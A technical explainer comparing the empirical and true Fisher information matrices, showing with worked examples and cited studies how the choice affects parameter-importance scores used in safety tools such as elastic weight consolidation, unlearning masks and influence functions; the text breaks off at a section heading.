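# Empirical Fisher approximations and their effect on safety tools that use parameter importance

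## What do the Fisher matrix and its empirical version measure?

The Fisher information matrix, from statistics, describes how strongly a probabilistic model's predictions respond to small changes in its parameters. In machine learning, the parameters are a neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and researchers commonly use the matrix to tell sensitive weights from insensitive ones. They often compute a substitute, the empirical Fisher, which is easier to program and can have very different values.

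Some safety work requires a measure of parameter importance, a score for how much a behaviour or loss would change if a given weight changed. A team that fine-tunes a chatbot on medical texts would like to preserve the weights that make it refuse harmful requests. A company that must remove someone's private data from a model would like to alter only the weights that store that data. An auditor who asks which training examples produced a worrying answer needs similar information, because an example's effect depends on how much the weights would differ without it.

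### Curvature as the cost of moving a weight

Training looks for weights $\theta$ that make a loss $L(\theta)$ small, where the loss is the model's average error on its training data. The gradient $\nabla L$ is the vector of first derivatives of the loss, one for each weight, and gives the local slope. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives and gives the exact local curvature. If an edit changes the weights by a small vector $\delta$, the second-order expansion of the loss is

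$$L(\theta+\delta) \approx L(\theta) + \nabla L(\theta)^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta .$$

At the end of successful training the gradient is close to zero, so the middle term is negligible and the edit changes the loss by about the curvature term. Moving weight $i$ alone by $\delta_i$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac12 H_{ii}\delta_i^2$. A step of 0.1 then raises the loss by 0.5 if $H_{ii}$ is 100, and by 0.00005 if $H_{ii}$ is 0.01.

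Deleting a weight means taking the step $-\theta_i$, which raises the loss by about $\tfrac12\theta_i^2 H_{ii}$. *Fishers for Free?* (Li, Dangel and colleagues, 2025) describes a pruning method that ranks weights by this score, with a Fisher in place of the Hessian. This formula applies when every other weight stays fixed. If the other weights can adjust to compensate, the increase becomes $\theta_i^2 / \big(2\,(H^{-1})_{ii}\big)$, which is never larger. A weight can therefore have a high score but matter little once the others adjust.

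The Hessian is hard to use directly for two reasons. It has $10^{18}$ entries for a network with a billion weights. It can also have negative curvature in some directions, and a penalty built on it would reward the model for moving its weights away from their current values in those directions. The Fisher matrices are just as large, but their diagonals are easier to estimate and their curvature is never negative.

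### Two formulas that differ in the label

Take a model that assigns a probability $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ to each possible label $y$ for an input $x$. In an image classifier $y$ is a category; in a language model $x$ is the text so far and $y$ is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The usual loss is the negative log of the probability that the model gave to the observed label. For $N$ inputs $x_n$ with observed labels $y_n$, the true Fisher is

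$$F = \frac1N \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(y\mid x_n)} \left[ \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x_n)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x_n)^\top \right]$$

and the empirical Fisher is

$$\tilde F = \frac1N \sum_{n=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_n\mid x_n)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_n\mid x_n)^\top .$$

Both are averages of a gradient multiplied by itself, so each diagonal entry is the average squared gradient for one weight. They use the same inputs, but the label $y$ comes from the model's own predictions in $F$ and from the data in $\tilde F$. Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*, call the gradients in the true Fisher "would-be" gradients because they belong to labels that the model might have produced but the dataset may not contain.

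A two-class classifier with a single output score shows how much the empirical Fisher can differ from the true Fisher. Suppose it gives probability 0.9 to class A. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score has size 0.1 if the label is A and 0.9 if the label is B. The empirical Fisher is the square of the observed derivative, so it is 0.01 for an example labelled A and 0.81 for an example labelled B, perhaps by mistake. The true Fisher averages the two squares using the model's own probabilities, so it is $0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.81 = 0.09$ for either example. Over a dataset of such examples, the two averages are equal if one label in ten is B, meaning that the model's confidence matches the data.

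The empirical Fisher uses gradients at the training labels $y_n$, whereas a sampling estimate of the true Fisher would draw a label from the model's predictive distribution for each input and take the gradient there. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) point out in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* that the empirical Fisher is therefore not a sampling estimate, despite its name, and need not converge to the true Fisher with more data.

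### The true Fisher as change in predictions

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, sets out its connection with the true Fisher: averaged over inputs, the divergence between the old model's predictions and the changed model's predictions is

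$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\theta+\delta}\big) \approx \tfrac12\, \delta^\top F \delta .$$

The expansion has no first-order term because the divergence is at its minimum when $\delta$ is zero. The true Fisher is therefore the local curvature of the change in the model's predictions.

It may seem odd that a product of first derivatives should equal a curvature. For any one label,

$$-\nabla^2 \log p = \nabla \log p\, \nabla \log p^\top - \frac{\nabla^2 p}{p} .$$

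To average over labels drawn from the model, we multiply the last term by $p$ and sum over all labels, which gives $\nabla^2 \sum_y p$. The probabilities sum to one for any weights, so this second derivative is zero and only the product of gradients remains. If we use observed labels instead, the last term may not average to zero, so the empirical Fisher is not a curvature in general.

For a small parameter change $\delta$, $\delta^\top \tilde F \delta$ is, to first order, the average squared change in the log-probability of the observed labels. *Complete-SVD* (Kalle, Ouerfelli and colleagues, 2026), a paper on compressing language models, points out that for each token of text, the empirical Fisher therefore penalises only changes in the log-probability of the token that actually came next. For example, after a harmful prompt, a model might give most of its probability to "I" and split the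 rest between "Sorry" and "Sure". If the recorded reply begins with "I", the empirical Fisher does not penalise an edit that moves probability from "Sorry" to "Sure" at this position and leaves "I" unchanged, although the true Fisher does.

Safety researchers often interpret the Fisher matrix in terms of KL divergence. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) measures the damage that fine-tuning does to a skill, such as refusing harmful requests, as the expected KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, and uses the Fisher matrix to approximate it to second order. The derivation assumes that the original model meets its developer's objectives exactly, which the paper acknowledges is an idealisation. It also averages over inputs that exercise the skill, which may look nothing like the fine-tuning data. Any Fisher score depends on the inputs used to compute it, so a different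 set of inputs can produce a different ranking of the weights.

### How the Fisher relates to the Hessian

So far the true Fisher is a curvature of predictions, while the cost of an edit called for the curvature of the loss. The two come together once one splits the loss into stages. The network turns an input into an output vector $f(x_n,\theta)$, and the loss compares this output with the label. Let $J_n$ be the matrix of first derivatives of the output with respect to the weights, and $A_n$ the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the output. The residual $r_n$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output. For squared error it is the prediction minus the target, $f - y$. For softmax classification, where the network's scores pass through a function that turns them into probabilities, it is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with a one at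 the correct class and zeros elsewhere (the one-hot label). The Hessian is then

$$H = \underbrace{\frac1N\sum_n J_n^\top A_n J_n}_{\text{GGN}} \;+\; \frac1N\sum_n \sum_m r_{n,m}\, \nabla^2_\theta f_m(x_n,\theta) ,$$

where $m$ runs over the components of the output. The first part is the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN). It is what remains of the Hessian when one treats the network as linear in its weights, which makes the second derivatives of $f$ vanish. The second part carries the network's own curvature, weighted by the residuals. Kunstner and colleagues bound the gap between the Hessian and the GGN in terms of the size of the residuals and the smoothness of the network, and the bound reaches zero when the model fits every example perfectly.

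For squared error, $A_n$ is the identity matrix. For softmax, it is $\mathrm{diag}(\pi_n) - \pi_n\pi_n^\top$, where $\pi_n$ holds the predicted probabilities. Neither matrix depends on the label. The true Fisher has the same outer factors $J_n$, but between them is the average of $rr^\top$ over labels drawn from the model. For these two losses that average equals $A_n$, so the true Fisher and the GGN are the same matrix. (In the two-class example above, the average and $A_n$ are both $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$.) Martens shows that the equality holds for a wider family of losses, but the softmax has to count as part of the loss and not as the network's last layer, which is easy to miss in code.

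| Matrix | What stands between $J_n^\top$ and $J_n$ | Role of the observed labels |
|---|---|---|
| GGN | $A_n$ | None, for squared error and softmax |
| True Fisher | Average of $rr^\top$ over the model's own labels | None |
| Empirical Fisher | $r_n r_n^\top$ at the observed label | Set the size and direction of every term |
| Hessian | $A_n$, with a further term outside the product | Enter through the residuals in that further term |

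The true Fisher therefore has two justifications as a measure of parameter importance, one based on the model's predictions and one based on the loss. These justifications apply to the empirical Fisher only if the model matches the data well enough.

### One name for two quantities

The term "empirical Fisher" refers to either matrix, depending on the field. In classical statistics, the Fisher information of such a model averages over the true distribution of inputs as well as over the model's labels. Nobody knows that distribution, so in practice one averages over the inputs in the dataset, and authors close to statistics call the result the empirical Fisher. Machine-learning authors call that same matrix the Fisher and reserve "empirical" for the version that also takes its labels from the data. *Inconsistency-Aware Minimization* (2026), on improving generalisation with unlabelled data,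 still follows the statistical usage. It writes "empirical FIM" (Fisher information matrix) for the Gauss-Newton matrix averaged over samples, which needs no labels. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), a thesis, avoids the ambiguity by stating that its definition involves no dataset labels.

A second confusion does more harm. Many papers compute the empirical Fisher but call it the "Fisher", which hides what the experiment measured. Martens objected to this as early as 2014. Li and colleagues explain that the diagonal of the empirical Fisher is the standard choice for parameter importance, then openly drop the word "empirical" for the rest of the paper. Other papers don't state which version they used. In *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025), van de Ven found that papers on elastic weight consolidation,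 a method for protecting old skills during new training, rarely describe how they compute the matrix, and that the most common implementation is cruder than the empirical Fisher. The method's original paper did not specify the calculation either, but it used the true Fisher, according to *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019).

A paper can also use the Fisher in its theory and the empirical Fisher in its experiments. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) uses the Fisher curvature around the aligned model to explain why harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals, but its experiments estimate an empirical Fisher from harmful prompts paired with refusals. *SafeAnchor* (2026), a method for adapting a language model to a series of domains without weakening its safety training, also computes the empirical version but acknowledges that it is a biased approximation. Kunstner and colleagues suggest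 that the name "empirical Fisher" is a "fateful historical misnomer" and that people should instead speak of the gradient's non-central second moment, which is the average of the gradient times itself.

### Tools that multiply by the matrix and tools that invert it

Whether a wrong value does damage, and of what kind, depends on where the matrix sits in a tool's formula. Several safety tools multiply by it or rank its entries:

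- Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_{ii}(\theta_i-\hat\theta_i)^2$ to the loss of a new task, so that each weight is tied to its old value $\hat\theta_i$ in proportion to its importance for the old task.
- Unlearning masks compare each weight's score on the data to forget with its score on the data to retain, and edit the weights that matter mainly to the former.
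- Searches for safety-critical weights look for the largest entries or leading directions of a Fisher computed on safety prompts; *SafeAnchor* keeps the directions that account for 90 per cent of the total.

Influence functions use the inverse of the curvature matrix to estimate how a model's output would change if one training example counted for more or less. They multiply the example's gradient by this inverse and compare the result with the gradient of the output. Some other data attribution methods use the inverse of a matrix of gradient products instead.

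In an example from Martens, a model has one weight, one training example and the loss $\tfrac12\theta^2$. The Hessian and the true Fisher are both 1 everywhere, but the empirical Fisher is $\theta^2$, which is 100 at $\theta = 10$ and 0.01 at $\theta = 0.1$. At $\theta = 0.1$, an EWC penalty based on the empirical Fisher would be a hundred times too weak and would barely keep the weight from drifting. An influence estimate that divides by the empirical Fisher would overstate the weight's response a hundredfold. At $\theta = 10$, the penalty would be a hundred times too strong and the influence estimate a hundred times too small.

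An error that multiplied the whole matrix by a constant would be mostly harmless, because it would leave rankings unchanged and practitioners could correct for it in EWC when they tune the strength $\lambda$. Errors that differ between weights or directions are more serious, and they affect the two groups of tools differently. Large curvatures dominate a product, so EWC and the masks depend mainly on accurate estimates for the most sensitive weights. Influence functions use the inverse, which is dominated by small curvatures, and these are usually the most poorly estimated. The empirical Fisher has at most one direction of non-zero curvature per training example. If it is computed on 500 examples for a network with a million weights, the full matrix is exactly zero along at least 999,500 independent directions. A penalty built on it would let the model move freely along all of them, and an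 influence function would have to divide by zero, which is one reason why implementations add a constant to the diagonal before inverting the matrix.

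## When does the empirical Fisher match the true one?

The empirical Fisher equals the true Fisher if the model's errors are, on average, as large as the model predicts. The reason is visible in least-squares regression, where the two formulas differ by a single factor.

### The squared residual

Consider a network that outputs one number, $f(x_n,\theta)$, and has the loss $\tfrac12\big(f(x_n,\theta)-y_n\big)^2$ on each example. Up to a constant, this is the negative log-likelihood of a model that expects targets to scatter around its output in a normal distribution of variance 1. Let $r_n = f(x_n,\theta)-y_n$ be the residual and $g_n = \nabla_\theta f(x_n,\theta)$ the gradient of the output. By the chain rule the gradient of the loss is $r_n g_n$, so the empirical Fisher is

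$$\tilde F = \frac1N\sum_n r_n^2\, g_n g_n^\top .$$

To get the true Fisher, we replace $y_n$ with a target drawn from the model's own normal distribution. The residual is then a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, so its square averages to 1 and drops out:

$$F = \frac1N\sum_n g_n g_n^\top .$$

Kunstner and colleagues point out that as the residuals go to zero, the true Fisher approaches the Hessian, while the empirical Fisher approaches zero. In a network that fits every training point exactly, the empirical Fisher assigns zero importance to every weight, even those whose movement would sharply raise the loss.

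The empirical Fisher weights each example by its squared residual. If every residual had the same size, this would only rescale the matrix, but in practice residuals differ. If two examples have equally large output gradients, they count equally in the true Fisher, but in the empirical Fisher an example with a residual of 2 counts 400 times as much as one with a residual of 0.1.

The same weighting appears with any differentiable loss, as Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, shows. The residual is now a vector, and $J_n$ is again the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs. If $u_n = J_n^\top r_n / \lVert r_n\rVert$ denotes the example's gradient with the size of the residual divided out, then

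$$\tilde F = \frac1N\sum_n \lVert r_n\rVert^2\, u_n u_n^\top .$$

Each example contributes one direction in weight space to the empirical Fisher, weighted by its squared residual. For a softmax classifier that gives the correct label a probability of $1-\varepsilon$, the squared residual shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. The example's contribution to the true Fisher also shrinks, because the entries of $\mathrm{diag}(\pi_n)-\pi_n\pi_n^\top$ are no larger than about $\varepsilon$, but only in proportion to $\varepsilon$. In classification, then, both matrices go to zero as the fit becomes perfect, the empirical one much faster.

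Wiest accepts the weighting for some uses. If the goal is for later training to leave the loss on each old example unchanged, then the penalty for changing those losses is, to first order, exactly the empirical Fisher. This follows without any argument about curvature. However, examples with a small loss gradient contribute little to the penalty, even though later training can still make the model forget them.

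### One surprising label against 9,800 ordinary ones

In a two-class classifier with a single output score, an example whose observed label has probability $p$ has weight $(1-p)^2$ in the empirical Fisher and $p(1-p)$ in the true Fisher.

At a probability of 0.99 on the observed label, the empirical value is 0.0001 and the true value is 0.0099. If the observed label is instead the one to which the model gave 0.01, the empirical value jumps to 0.9801 and the true value stays at 0.0099. One mislabelled example thus weighs as much in the empirical Fisher as about 9,800 well-fitted ones. The averages over a dataset depend on how many such examples it contains:

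| Share of labels that go against a 0.99 prediction | Empirical Fisher | True Fisher | Empirical divided by true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.0981 | 0.0099 | 9.9 |

The empirical and true Fisher agree on average when the model is wrong exactly as often as its probabilities imply. Even then, the 1% of examples the model gets wrong supply 99% of the empirical total. A sample of 100 examples has a 37% chance of containing none of them, which makes the empirical value 99 times too small. The true Fisher does not have this problem if one computes the average over the model's labels exactly.

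Sample size also matters in practice. *Affect and Effect* (2026), a study of emotion recognition from EEG recordings of brain activity, compared the two matrices as the number of examples grew. They converged in both direction and size, and the empirical Fisher needed at least about 500 examples to come close to the true one. The two converge like this only if the model's probabilities roughly match the data. With the proportions in the table's top or bottom row, a larger sample would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong value.

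To test the effect of wrong labels, Wiest trained small networks, with 32 hidden units, to separate 512 points into two classes after flipping some of the labels at random. With 5% of labels flipped, the squared residuals of the flipped examples were on average 81 times those of the clean ones. The flipped examples accounted for 78% of the empirical Fisher's trace, which is the sum of its diagonal entries. They also changed its leading direction, whose alignment with the direction from the clean examples alone averaged 0.43 over 20 runs, where 1 means identical. With 20% flipped, the ratio of squared residuals fell to 11, probably because the networks had become less confident, and the alignment rose to 0.88. The flipped examples still accounted for 74% of the trace.

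After Wiest divided out the squared residuals, the 5% of points with flipped labels supplied about 5% of the trace. They had dominated because of the weighting, not because the points themselves were unusual. An importance score from the empirical Fisher can therefore depend mostly on annotation errors. A developer who computes the score on safety data with a few wrongly labelled replies may protect the weights that those replies affect most.

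### Is the empirical Fisher a Gauss-Newton matrix?

Some authors justify the empirical Fisher by treating the model as certain. Kalle and colleagues derive it by replacing the model's predictions with a distribution that puts all its probability on the correct label, arguing that this label matters most to the loss. But the approximation's relative error grows as the model approaches certainty. In the two-class case, when the prediction is right, the ratio of the empirical weight to the true one is $(1-p)/p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct label. This ratio is 1/9 at $p = 0.9$, 1/99 at 0.99 and 1/999 at 0.999.

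A more technical argument appeals to the definition of the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix. The GGN depends on where one splits the loss into an outer function and an inner function, because it keeps the curvature of the outer function and drops that of the inner one. The usual split puts the boundary at the network's output. If one instead takes the probability of the observed label, $b_n(\theta)=p_\theta(y_n\mid x_n)$, as the inner function and $-\log b_n$ as the outer one, the GGN formula gives

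$$\frac{1}{b_n^2}\,\nabla b_n \nabla b_n^\top = \nabla\log p_\theta(y_n\mid x_n)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y_n\mid x_n)^\top ,$$

which is the example's term in the empirical Fisher. Formally, then, the empirical Fisher is a Gauss-Newton matrix.

Kunstner and colleagues accept the algebra but reply that this split loses the useful curvature. For least squares, $b_n$ is proportional to $\exp(-\tfrac12 r_n^2)$, so the loss is the negative logarithm of an exponential. The logarithm and the exponential cancel in the loss, but the split keeps only the logarithm's curvature and discards the exponential's, which is the term $-\nabla^2 b_n/b_n$. At a perfect fit, the discarded term equals $g_n g_n^\top$, the example's entire contribution to the Hessian, and the retained term is zero.

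In the usual GGN, the gradient of the outer function is the residual, which goes to zero as the fit improves, so the dropped term does too. The empirical Fisher's outer function is $-\log b$, whose gradient, $-1/b$, can never be zero when $b$ is a probability. Kunstner and colleagues therefore propose a stricter definition that counts a split only if the outer gradient can in principle reach zero, which excludes the empirical Fisher. Without some such condition, calling a matrix a GGN guarantees very little, since treating the whole loss as the outer function makes the GGN equal to the Hessian.

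Martens attributes the problem to the labels. The Hessian of the training loss averages each example's Hessian at the observed labels, while the true Fisher averages it at labels drawn from the model. Using the observed labels in the true Fisher's average therefore gives the Hessian, not the empirical Fisher. Martens adds that comparisons published in 2002 and 2010 found the GGN much better than the empirical Fisher as a curvature matrix for training neural networks.

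### Agreement at a minimum

A common defence of the empirical Fisher is that it converges to the true one once training has reached a good solution. Kunstner and colleagues give the conditions under which this is correct. The model must be correctly specified, meaning that some setting of its weights reproduces the true probability of every label for every input. There must also be enough data, relative to the model's capacity, for training to recover that setting. As the number of examples grows, the observed labels then behave like draws from the model, and at the minimum the two matrices converge to each other and to the Hessian.

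Being at a minimum is not enough, as their experiments with logistic regression illustrate. They drew 1,000 points from two equally common classes, each a normally distributed cloud in the plane. Logistic regression assumes that the log-odds of the classes change linearly across the plane, which holds for such clouds if they have the same shape and spread. When the clouds met this condition, the model was correctly specified, and the empirical Fisher at the minimum was a good approximation to the true one. They also tested two misspecified cases, one where the variance of one cloud was three times that of the other, and one where the clouds were stretched along different diagonals. In both, the empirical Fisher gave a distorted picture of the loss around the minimum, and more data would not have corrected it.

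The misspecified models classified at least 85% of the points correctly, compared with 73% for the correctly specified one. High accuracy therefore does not guarantee that the two matrices agree, because a classifier can classify most points correctly and still give them the wrong probabilities.

A companion experiment on linear regression shows how misspecification can change a ranking of weights. Kunstner and colleagues fitted a straight line to data from the curve $y = x + \tfrac12x^2$ plus noise of variance 1, with $x$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. For a large sample, one can work out both matrices by hand. The best line has slope 1 and intercept 0.5, and the true Fisher is 1 for both parameters. The empirical Fisher is 3.5 for the slope and 1.5 for the intercept. The line fits worst at extreme values of $x$, where the slope also has the largest effect on the output, so the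 squared residuals inflate the slope's score more than the intercept's.

In another of their datasets, the data did follow a line, but the noise had variance 2, twice what the model assumed. At the minimum of the loss, the empirical Fisher would be about twice the true one for both parameters. This error doesn't change how the parameters rank in importance, and tuning the penalty strength could correct for it.

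The flexibility that lets a deep network represent almost any set of probabilities may help it meet the specification requirement, but it makes the data requirement much harder to meet, because a large network can fit its training set almost perfectly. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025), a text on optimisation algorithms, warns that the two matrices can differ when a model is poorly calibrated, but lists overparameterised models that fit the training data exactly among the cases where they agree. The least-squares formulas contradict the second claim, since the empirical Fisher is zero at an exact fit and the true Fisher generally is not. In classification, the absolute difference shrinks as both matrices approach zero, but their ratio moves further from 1.

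### Away from the minimum

Early in training, a model's probabilities have little to do with the data, so the two Fishers lack even this limited agreement. Kunstner and colleagues examined how the mismatch affects optimisation. Natural gradient descent multiplies the gradient of the loss by the inverse of the true Fisher before each step, which lengthens steps in flat directions and shortens them in steep ones. They compared it with a version that uses the empirical Fisher on small regression and classification problems. They used linear models so that no feature of deep networks could confuse the result, and tuned the step size and damping (the constant that stabilises the inverse) separately for each method.

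On a1a, a classification dataset, the empirical-Fisher and true-Fisher methods behaved alike. On a breast-cancer dataset, the empirical Fisher gave roughly the right direction but steps of the wrong length. On the Boston housing data, the two matrices sometimes produced updates in almost opposite directions. Neither matrix has negative curvature, so both updates still pointed downhill, which is possible only if each was almost at a right angle to the gradient. The true Fisher also did better on four other regression datasets. If anything, the set-up of the classification problems favoured the empirical Fisher, because training started with all weights at zero, where both classes have probability 0.5 and the two matrices are equal.

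When Kunstner and colleagues started the Boston regression near its minimum, the empirical Fisher approximated the true one well and the methods hardly differed. When they started far from the minimum, the residuals were large. Their squares inflated the matrix, and its inverse made the steps very small whatever the curvature. Safety tools usually compute the matrix after training, so they avoid the most severe inflation. The residuals may still be large if the tools evaluate a trained model on data unlike its training set.

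Because it uses squared gradients, the empirical Fisher is also sensitive to the scale of the loss. Lin, Dangel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can We Remove the Square-Root in Adaptive Gradient Methods?* that multiplying a loss by a constant $c$ multiplies its Hessian by $c$ but a product of its gradients by $c^2$. Code that divides each example's loss by a batch size of 100 before squaring the gradients therefore shrinks the empirical Fisher by a factor of 10,000, while the curvature shrinks by a factor of only 100.

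Lin and colleagues partially defend the empirical Fisher by redefining it. They treat all the labels in a batch as one joint outcome, whose log-probability is the sum of the individual log-probabilities. Replacing the model's labels with the observed ones then gives the outer product of the summed gradient with itself, instead of a sum of one outer product per example. With a suitable correction for averaging, this version scales as a Hessian should, and they use it successfully in optimisers that accumulate it over many steps. It would not work as a measure of importance at the end of training, because at a minimum of the loss the summed gradient over the full dataset is zero. The matrix is then zero too, however well or badly the model fits individual examples.

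### A measure of gradient noise

If the empirical Fisher is such a poor curvature matrix, its popularity in optimisation needs another explanation. Kunstner and colleagues suggest that it measures noise. Training usually estimates the gradient from a few randomly chosen examples, and the estimate varies with the choice. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the gradient from a single random example, then

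$$\tilde F = \Sigma + \nabla L\,\nabla L^\top .$$

At a minimum, the average gradient $\nabla L$ is zero, so the empirical Fisher is the covariance of the individual gradients. Its diagonal is then the variance of each weight's gradient across examples. An optimiser that takes smaller steps where this variance is large can make steadier progress, even without information about curvature.

Kunstner and colleagues present this as a possible explanation that needs more research. It also applies less directly to Adam, the most widely used optimiser of this family, which divides by the square root of an average of squared gradients and so is even less like a curvature method. But the formula itself is exact, and it explains why success in optimisation is weak evidence about parameter importance. If a certain weight is already at the best value for every example, the gradients for that weight do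 not differ between examples and the noise is zero, although moving the weight might raise the loss on all of them.

The noise can still resemble curvature, since both grow with the output gradients $g_n$. If the squared residuals vary little, or vary independently of those gradients, the empirical Fisher is roughly a multiple of the true one and ranks the weights in the same order. This may help explain why crude scores often work. For instance, Li and colleagues found that squared gradients reused from an optimiser performed similarly to a separately computed Fisher in five applications, though both scores used observed labels.

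### Calibration on the data used

For the two-class model, one can write the difference between the matrices exactly. Let $y_n$ be 1 if the observed label is class A and 0 if it is class B, let $p_n$ be the model's probability for class A, and let $g_n$ be the gradient of the output score. Subtracting the two formulas gives

$$\tilde F - F = \frac1N\sum_n (y_n-p_n)(1-2p_n)\, g_n g_n^\top .$$

The factor $y_n-p_n$ is the difference between the outcome and the prediction. Its average over a group of examples is zero if class A occurs as often as the model predicts, which is the definition of calibration. The gap between the matrices is therefore a weighted average of calibration errors. A minimum guarantees only that $\sum_n (y_n-p_n)\,g_n$ is zero, and this sum weights the same errors differently. In the misspecified logistic regression, over-prediction in one part of the plane cancelled under-prediction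 in another in the gradient, but not in the empirical Fisher.

For the importance of a single weight $i$, the factor $g_n g_n^\top$ becomes $g_{n,i}^2$, the squared effect of that weight on the score. Examples whose score does not depend on the weight contribute nothing to the sum. So for each weight, the model must be calibrated on the examples that use it, and large errors are possible even when the model is well calibrated over the whole dataset.

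Suppose a classifier gives 0.99 to its preferred label on every example and is wrong 1% of the time overall. Half of the examples are plainly harmful prompts, on which it is never wrong, and the other half are ambiguous prompts, on which it is wrong 2% of the time. One weight affects the score only on the harmful prompts, and another affects it equally strongly but only on the ambiguous ones. Within its own half, each weight has a true Fisher value of 0.0099, but the empirical value is 0.0001 for the first weight and 0.0197 for the second. The two weights are equally important by the true Fisher, but the second is 197 times as important as the first by the empirical Fisher.

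With more than two classes, the model's probabilities for all the labels have to be right. Many studies test only confidence calibration, meaning whether a model's preferred answer is correct as often as its probability implies. A language model could pass that test and still divide the remaining probability wrongly among the other tokens. The residuals would then point in the wrong directions on average. In regression, the squared residuals must average to the variance that the model assumes, including among the examples that depend most on a given weight.

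The empirical Fisher can match the true one without exact calibration. Calibration errors can cancel by chance, and in a two-class model the factor $1-2p_n$ is zero at a probability of 0.5, so errors there have no effect. For a confident model, though, small errors in probability have large effects. If a model predicts with 0.99 confidence but is wrong 2% of the time instead of 1%, the empirical Fisher doubles.

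### Memorising classifiers and language models

A classifier that trains on the same images many times can memorise their labels. It might then assign the correct label an average probability of 0.99 on its training set, yet classify every image correctly. Its confidence on those images is therefore lower than its accuracy, and the empirical Fisher is far smaller than the true Fisher.

On new images the error can reverse. If the same classifier still assigns probability 0.99 to its preferred label but is right only 90% of the time, it is overconfident, and the empirical Fisher is about ten times too large (bottom row of the table). The direction of the error therefore depends on the data as well as the model. Switching from training to held-out data does not by itself solve the problem, because it can replace an underestimate with an overestimate.

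The empirical Fisher is more likely to match the true one in large language models. Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, the average negative log-probability of the next token. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) explains that this amounts to minimising the KL divergence from the data distribution to the model's, which encourages the model's probabilities to match the frequencies in the text. If the model sees most passages only once, it has little chance to memorise them, so its residuals on training text resemble those on new text. Language also leaves real uncertainty about the next token, so the residuals do not shrink to zero even for an excellent model.

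The evidence supports this picture for base models, which have had only pretraining. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work and concludes that these models are typically calibrated on the next token. It also offers an explanation that does not require a perfect model. If a model were right only 60% of the time when it was 70% confident, it could reduce its loss on new text by lowering its confidence in those cases. Training should find improvements this easy to learn, and once it has, this kind of miscalibration is gone. The argument is weaker for groups of examples that the model cannot easily recognise, and it does not ensure calibration within the group of examples that use a particular weight.

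Later training can undo a base model's calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues tested whether the probability a model gives to an answer's meaning matches how often that answer is correct, using models from several families with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated. Models tuned to follow instructions with reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred outputs, were systematically miscalibrated. The test covered whole answers rather than single tokens, so it does not directly measure the empirical Fisher's error, but it is a reason not to assume that a chatbot keeps its base model's calibration.

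The choice of text also matters, because a model can be calibrated on ordinary web pages but miscalibrated on a few hundred harmful prompts paired with refusals. If developers trained it on those refusals for several passes, it may give nearly all its probability to each recorded token. The empirical Fisher would then be smallest on the refusals the model has learned best. If someone else wrote the refusals in a style the model would rarely use, their tokens would have low probability and the empirical Fisher would be too large. The highest scores could then go to weights that control wording rather than to those that determine whether the model refuses.

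## How large is the gap in trained networks, and what other errors come with it?

Measuring the gap directly requires computing the full matrices, which is feasible only for very small networks. In *On the interplay between noise and curvature*, Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019) reduced three image datasets to 7 × 7 pixel greyscale pictures and trained five kinds of model on them, from logistic regression to small convolutional networks. They computed the Hessian, the true Fisher and the empirical Fisher ten times over 750,000 training steps. For their network with one hidden layer, which has about 4,200 weights, each of these matrices has about 18 million entries.

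The ratio of the traces measured the matrices' relative sizes, and the cosine between matrices measured how closely their directions matched. The cosine is 1 if one matrix is a positive multiple of the other. At the start of training, the Hessian was aligned with neither Fisher, but the alignment soon improved, and the cosines between all three matrices became very high. The true Fisher and the Hessian also had almost the same trace, while the empirical Fisher's was larger. In these networks, then, the empirical Fisher was roughly the Hessian times a constant.

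Thomas and colleagues do not say whether these ratios come from training or test images. On test images, an overfitted classifier makes confident mistakes, which should make the empirical Fisher larger. On the training images, the two Fishers eventually coincided for some models but stayed far apart for others, even at a low training loss.

Their theory explains why a low loss does not guarantee a small gap. The squared distance between the two Fishers is at most a constant times the $\chi^2$ divergence, which is the sum of $(p-q)^2/q$ over all outcomes, where $p$ is an outcome's true probability and $q$ is its predicted probability. Suppose a class occurs 1% of the time for some input, but the model predicts 0.01%. The average loss is only about 0.04 higher than it would be with a correct prediction, but the divergence is about 1 instead of 0.

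An empirical Fisher much larger than the true one on held-out data is a sign of overfitting. The Takeuchi information criterion, a formula from 1976, estimates how far a model's test loss will exceed its training loss as $\mathrm{Tr}(H^{-1}\tilde F)/N$, with both matrices taken over the true data distribution. If the empirical Fisher is $\alpha$ times the Hessian, this estimate is proportional to $\alpha$. Thomas and colleagues found that the criterion, computed on test images, predicted the gap between test and training loss very well. The simpler ratio $\mathrm{Tr}(\tilde F)/\mathrm{Tr}(F)$ also tracked this gap, but overestimated it when it was small.

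Two matrices can have a high cosine and still differ greatly in their small curvatures, because the cosine depends almost entirely on the largest ones. For example, the diagonal matrices with entries (100, 1) and (100, 0.01) have a cosine of 0.99995, but their inverses differ by a factor of 100 in the second direction.

### Leading and trailing directions in a transformer

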